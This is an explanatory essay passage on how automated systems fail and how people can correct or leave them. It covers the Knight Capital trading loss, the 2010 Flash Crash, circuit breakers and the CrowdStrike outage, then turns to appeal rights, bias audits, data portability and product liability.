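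Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to stock exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

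A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the scheme began, the setting switched on Power Peg on that server, and Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

Starting on 27 July, Knight had released the new code to a few servers at a time. A staged release reveals a fault only if the early stages use the faulty part, and the orders that used this setting did not arrive until 1 August.

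The monitoring failed too. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A risk-monitoring screen let managers see large positions building up, but it did not show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. A simple comparison of the orders entering the program with those leaving it could have revealed the fault, even to somebody who had never seen the code.

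Knight also had a $2 million cap on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the cap in less than a second. Nobody can react that fast, so a cap on a system like this has to stop the system automatically.

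Knight lost about seven cents on every dollar of these positions. At that rate, an automatic stop at $20 million in positions would have limited the loss to about $1.4 million.

Knight then tried a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the software. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. But incoming orders still used the setting, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. An old version is safe only if it can handle present conditions, and an organisation should check that before it needs to roll back.

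Knight could have disconnected the program, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so. They looked for the fault while the program kept trading and lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the program itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

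### The Flash Crash

Knight's losses came from one faulty program, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came from the combined effect of programs that were mostly working as their owners intended. The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price). Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces how it happened.

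At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already falling, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Their price followed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The firm had given its selling algorithm a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Other traders could raise this limit on how fast the algorithm sold. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

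In one 14-second period that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The algorithm finished its sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same firm had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

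Traders who watched the usual signs could have missed the danger before the flash crash. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech about the investigation, SEC adviser Gregg Berman explained that the number of offers close to the current price stayed steady for most of the day, while total offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000.

The futures price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to place new orders. That explanation is plausible. The recovery did not depend on stopping the algorithm, which kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. But we can't tell from a single pause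 whether prices would have recovered without it.

In one stock market crash, each trading firm had a good reason to stop, but by stopping together they made the crash worse for everyone who still had to sell. Many firms had programs that shut down automatically after large price changes. Their staff didn't know whether the prices were real or a data error, so some firms reduced their trading and others withdrew. With so few buyers left, shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble fell as much as 36% during the day, and some other shares traded for a penny.

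Some firms went back to trading by hand, but they could handle only some of their usual stocks because trading volume had risen almost tenfold. A fallback that works on a normal day may have far too little capacity for an emergency.

After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. This kind of rollback was possible because the exchanges had records of every trade and the power to undo them. But a sale at half the 2:40 price didn't meet the 60% threshold, so the seller got nothing back.

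### Do trading halts calm a market?

Later in 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price range and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range. These pauses can affect much of the market in a crisis. In March 2020, more than 28% of the stocks listed on the two main US exchanges were paused at least once, compared with 1.4% that January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

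After the crash of 1987, regulators introduced circuit breakers that stop trading across the whole US stock market, but the Flash Crash was not large enough to trigger them. Under the version in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made these rules permanent.

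A trading halt gives people time to check what is happening. But anyone who expects one has a reason to sell first, because they won't be able to sell during it. If many people do this, they push the price towards the threshold and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. When trading resumed after the pause, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then abandoned the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information. Prices were already falling, though, so we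 can't tell from two days how far they would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold that triggers a trading halt, which makes a halt more likely. In trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. This supports the model, but falling markets are usually volatile anyway, so the circuit breaker may explain only part of the increase.

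The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) studied the four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020 and reached a different conclusion. On average, selling pressure eased and prices steadied after trading resumed. Traders also tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. However, the WFE represents exchanges, which operate circuit breakers, and its study covered only four halts in one unusual month.

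Hui Chen, an economist who helped build the model, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached those halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that he told MIT's business school the market would probably have been fine without them. If he is right, the calm afterwards doesn't prove that the halts were necessary.

I think the evidence for halting trading during a breakdown is stronger than the evidence for halting it during an ordinary fall in prices. Chen recommends higher thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of watching price alone. The theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds that a halt triggered by volatility would reduce the magnet effect. Regulators would need to choose these signs carefully, because two common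 ones, trading volume and offers near the current price, were misleading during the Flash Crash.

### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

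CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of Falcon was designed to receive 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as updates accepted any value in the 21st place. When the July update made Falcon check that value, the program tried to read data that was not there, and Windows crashed.

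CrowdStrike had tested this feature and released four earlier updates for it without trouble. But none of those tests or updates had checked the 21st value, so the faulty part had never been tried. The clean record therefore put no upper bound on how often that part would fail, no matter how many computers had run the earlier updates.

A staged release would probably have caught the fault, because the update could crash a computer almost as soon as it arrived. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But smaller updates like this one did not go through those stages (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). CrowdStrike has since started releasing these smaller updates in stages too, and has given customers more control over when they arrive.

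Rarer faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault crashes one computer in 100,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has a 99% chance of showing nothing wrong.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many computers that had already crashed kept restarting and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows computers connected to its service did not return to about 99% of its previous level until 29 July.

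The outage also shows why a backup may not help. Suppose a hospital has two computer systems, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each system's failures come from a security program that both use, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year. The second system still helps with other faults, but not when the shared program fails.

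A good fallback therefore has to avoid the parts most likely to fail in both systems. It might be a computer with different security software, or a printed list of patients and their medicines. It also needs enough staff who have practised using it.

Organisations that had the same problem recovered at different speeds. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other large US airlines returned to normal sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which disputed how much of the disruption it had caused.

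### Who can afford to stop?

An off switch can stop a failure that nobody predicted, as long as the system can't prevent people from using the switch. But as Wiener pointed out, somebody has to know when to use it. The operator must also be able to cope without the system. A hospital might recognise a fault in its patient records system at once and still keep it running, because doctors would have no other way to find out which drugs a patient is taking.

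In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a developer can stop work even when it has strong commercial reasons to continue. But OpenAI could decide alone, and a company can delay a training run without interrupting anyone's wages or medical care. The pauses do not show that a society could stop using a system it already depends on, such as its main payment network, without a fallback for at least the most urgent payments that same day.

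## Which rights and institutions let people correct or leave a system?

Whoever runs a system controls its caps, staged releases and off switches. A driver whose delivery app has locked her out can't switch the software off or return it to an earlier version. She can try to get the decision changed, ask someone independent to examine the system, move to another company or claim compensation.

### Contesting a decision

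In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments until it had given her a hearing, because someone entitled to welfare might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting for one. The state had to tell her its reasons and let her give her side and question witnesses. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence and explain it.

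The same elements would make an appeal work for the driver. Suppose the app suspends her because its software can't match her face to her photo. The company would tell her why the same day and show her the two pictures. She would send a new photo and her driving licence to an employee who has the power to restore her account and must answer within three days. Unless there is a safety risk, she would keep working until then. If the company gives no reason, she won't know to send her licence. If the reviewer can only pass complaints on, or has no deadline, she may wait for months. And if she can't work while she waits, she may lose her car before her account is restored.

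An EU directive on platform work requires a platform to give a worker written reasons for suspending her account and to answer her request for a review within two weeks. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. But the directive does not require the platform to keep her account open during the review.

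Courts can provide protection that is otherwise missing. When Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, many budgets fell sharply, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. Some of those affected sued, and a federal court barred the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice while the case continued. In 2016, the court ruled against the formula. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records collected to build it because they contained errors or gaps.

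Most people never appeal, even when they have a good chance of winning. A 2025 analysis by the health policy organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about one in ten of all refusals.

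People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 82%. Staff also made some of these decisions without an algorithm. But if even a quarter of the refusals that nobody appealed were mistaken, about 700,000 of those requests for treatment should have been approved.

A right to appeal also doesn't help people who learn of the decision too late to use it. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It sent questions to people's online benefit accounts, which many had stopped checching after they found work. The state treated their silence as a sign of guilt, and many people missed the 30-day deadline for an appeal. By then they could owe the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the program had decided without staff and found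 that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a rule the city proposed in October 2026 against customer-service "doom loops". Companies would have to transfer a customer to a human in a single step or, if nobody is available, explain how to get human help. This would save people a good deal of frustration, but reaching an employee helps little if that employee has no authority to change a decision.

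### Auditing without the code

Appeals correct one case at a time, as they did with Robodebt. An audit can show that a system treats many people wrongly, including people who never complain.

An auditor who can't see the code can test a system by changing one fact and comparing the results. In 2020, iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, rejected a woman's job application. She applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, sued the company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

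Two applications were enough to raise suspicion because the alleged rule had no exceptions. If a tool lowers older people's chances only slightly, an auditor needs hundreds of applications or the employer's own records, which let her compare how different groups fared. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look.

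The ratio can change a lot if some applicants did not give their sex. Suppose another 50 applicants left it out, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 50, it advanced 40 of 150 women, or 27%. If it advanced all 50, the rate was 90 of 150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

Even with complete data, an auditor learns only that groups fare differently. She needs access to the system, or at least permission to run her own tests on it, to find out why they do, whether the tool was wrong about a particular applicant, or how it would treat kinds of applicants missing from the records.

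### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. According to the department, employers may not use an automated hiring tool without a bias audit and notices to candidates. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios, but the law does not forbid using a tool that does badly in the audit.

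For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched for these documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A missing audit might mean that an employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has hidden a bad result.

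Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports. About half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Most individual ratios were above 0.8, but 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated bounds like those in the example and found that in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share was 28%.

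Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and one auditor gave fictional applicants random scores. Employers can also publish an audit based on other companies' applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other employers seem to have published results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools, so a reader can't tell how any one employer treats its own applicants.

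Enforcement has been weak too. It depends on complaints, but a job seeker rarely knows whether a tool has scored her, and she can't sue under the law herself. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

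The department now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These resources may help it find employers who ignore the law, but won't help with employers who can lawfully decide that the law doesn't cover them.

### Registers and the audit laws of 2026

People have to know that a system exists before they can audit it. The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022, partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems. Only 5% of them were in the register, which was voluntary. Britain made its own register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

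According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City's list of algorithmic tools reached a record length in March 2026, but the city depends on its agencies to report what they use. Agencies that report honestly attract questions they could avoid by staying silent. One remedy would be to forbid agencies to rely on any decision made with an unlisted system, which would give them a reason to report the systems they use.

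State lawmakers also took up auditing in 2026, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405, which both dated from 2025. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state, restricted their ties to the companies they audit and given people a way to report misconduct.

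Auditors report more truthfully when they are independent of the companies they audit, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories went on to pollute less. Similarly, if AI developers could choose a lenient certifier, a defence like the one in the first version of SB 813 would protect them from lawsuits without making their models safer.

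State laws may not last either. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Such a ban would be more likely to block rules for developers than rules for employers who use AI.

At the federal level, companies have so far made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor might embarrass itself but would not break the law. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find. New York's experience suggests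 that a legal duty also achieves little if companies can decide whether it applies to them.

### Leaving for another provider

People can leave a system without proving that anything is wrong with it, but leaving may be expensive. Suppose a clinic pays €2,000 a month for scheduling software and could get an equally good program for €1,500. If moving its records and retraining its staff would cost €30,000, the clinic would need five years to recover the money. The supplier can therefore treat the clinic rather badly before the clinic leaves.

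Data portability lets customers take their data with them in a form another provider can use. If this cut the clinic's cost of moving to €6,000, the clinic would recover the money in a year. Interoperability lets customers of different providers deal with one another, as people with different email companies do. It would help a student who wants to leave a social network without losing touch with her friends.

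Portability can help even the customers who stay. Until 1993, American businesses that changed phone companies lost their toll-free numbers, which they had often spent years advertising. Brian Viard found in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) that AT&T and MCI reduced their margins once customers could keep their numbers. The EU's Data Act takes a similar approach to cloud computing and forbids providers to charge customers for switching from 12 January 2027.

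Software companies can depend on a supplier as much as their customers do. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. After Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

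The programmers who used Cursor had no say in OpenAI's withdrawal. They were less dependent on OpenAI because they could choose another developer's model. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that they could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying access directly from OpenAI. Cursor had more to lose, because it could not build a replacement for OpenAI's models in 76 days.

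In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended access on the day of the deadline and made a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, now called Grok Build, also gained access to OpenAI's newest models. The agreement includes stronger protections against misuse, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind or describe the protections in detail. Programmers therefore can't tell what might lead to a future cutoff. Like Pettit's slave, they got what they wanted only when someone else chose to give it to them. OpenAI's power was more limited than a master's, though, and a supplier that could never withdraw a powerful model could not stop a customer from misusing it.

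A right to leave is worth less when every alternative is equally opaque, but it still has some value. A programmer can give two models the same ten tasks and keep the one that makes fewer mistakes, without knowing how either works. This gives both developers a reason to reduce the mistakes she can see, but much less reason to reduce those she can't, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for two years. For those, she needs an auditor or a public record of failures.

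New York's law relies on job seekers to read the published audits of hiring tools and avoid employers whose tools look unfair, but so few employers publish an audit that the tools are hard to compare. An employer doesn't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it, so a job seeker who wants to avoid the tool may have to give up the job. Even then, she may face the same tool at other employers. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject only one good candidate in 100,000. If they all use one tool that makes the same mistake every time, all five reject one in ten.

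### Making someone pay

Liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm, gives the company that can inspect a system a reason to do so. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses harms 100 patients a year, and each loses €20,000 on average, for a total of €2 million. The company that makes the program could prevent half of this harm by spending €500,000 a year on extra testing. The testing is worth doing because it prevents €1 million of harm.

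Testing costs the company €500,000 and saves it nothing if it never has to pay compensation. If it would otherwise have to compensate every patient, testing saves it €1 million, a net gain of €500,000. If only one patient in ten would win a claim, testing saves just €100,000, and the company has no financial reason to test. Testing saves more than it costs only if more than half of the patients would win. The rules on who must prove what therefore matter as much as the duty to compensate.

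A person can sometimes win a case over an automated system without technical evidence. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. Moffatt had a screenshot, and nobody had to find out why the chatbot had made the mistake.

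Injuries are usually harder to prove, and the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive partly for this reason. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer can be liable for a fault that an update introduces or for failing to supply a security update.

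The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

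The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A patient injured by a faulty program can claim under it, but someone who loses a job or loan because of one cannot. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

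In the United States, employers are responsible for illegal discrimination whether a person or a program made the decision, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains. But most employers rent their tools and can't inspect them. In 2024, a federal judge allowed job applicants to pursue a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, is liable as the employers' agent. She did not decide whether the software discriminates. If that argument succeeds, liability will fall on the vendor, which is best placed to find faults in the software.

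Evidence from medicine suggests that liability makes people more careful. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable harm to hospital patients generally rose after five US states limited damages for medical malpractice. But liability can also keep useful products off the market. After a wave of lawsuits over jaw implants, companies that supplied materials for medical implants faced a much higher risk of being sued. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that innovation in implants fell considerably. A company that supplies one AI model to thousands of other firms might react to such a risk in the same way.

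### What companies admit

Liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit in New York gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. *Null Compliance* calculates that the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year. A lawsuit can cost far more, so some employers may prefer not to know whether their systems discriminate. A court could discourage this by presuming that a system is defective if the company hasn't tested it, much as the new EU directive does when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

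Few large companies publicly acknowledge the risk that people will lose agency to AI. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for 24 risks from AI. Only four companies acknowledged loss of human agency, a broad category that includes both delegating key decisions to AI and becoming less able to think. Six acknowledged that users might rely on AI too much, and 41 acknowledged discrimination.

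Of the 100 companies, 71 reported taking steps to reduce risks from AI. But their descriptions were usually too vague for the researchers to match a measure to a risk, so the number of companies trying to protect people's agency is unknown. Companies may also do more or less than they report. The sample includes only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and state which measures address each one. They point out that when Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Emissions are easier to report than loss of agency because everyone can count them in tonnes, but a company could report how many people appealed against its automated decisions, how many succeeded and how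 long they waited.

### Who can use each power

| Power | Cost to the person affected | Speed | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting | Little for a simple appeal, a lot in court | Days or weeks if there is a deadline, otherwise months or years | People who never learn of the decision or can't manage an appeal |
| Auditing | Usually nothing, because an employer, regulator or charity pays | Months, and often after the harm | Members of small groups, people with missing data, and anyone with an unusual error in her own case |
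| Leaving | The cost of switching | Immediate if an alternative is ready | People with only one provider, such as benefit claimants and defendants |
| Claiming compensation | Small in a simple tribunal, otherwise often a lawyer's fees | Often years | People whose losses are too small to sue over or of a kind the law doesn't cover |

For someone who needs her wages this week, a quick appeal that suspends the decision helps more than the other three. It doesn't help the next person affected by the same fault unless the organisation has to look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. An audit or a large compensation claim can make the organisation fix the fault for everyone, but usually too late to help the first victim.

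All four powers are easiest to use for people with time, money and confidence, but an organisation that acts for many people at once can make up for some of this. The POWER Act, a New York City bill announced in October 2026, would let individuals sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and let non-profit groups sue on behalf of the public, according to Legal 500. Such a group could collect hundreds of similar complaints, pay for one audit and bring one case, including for people who never knew software had made the decision.
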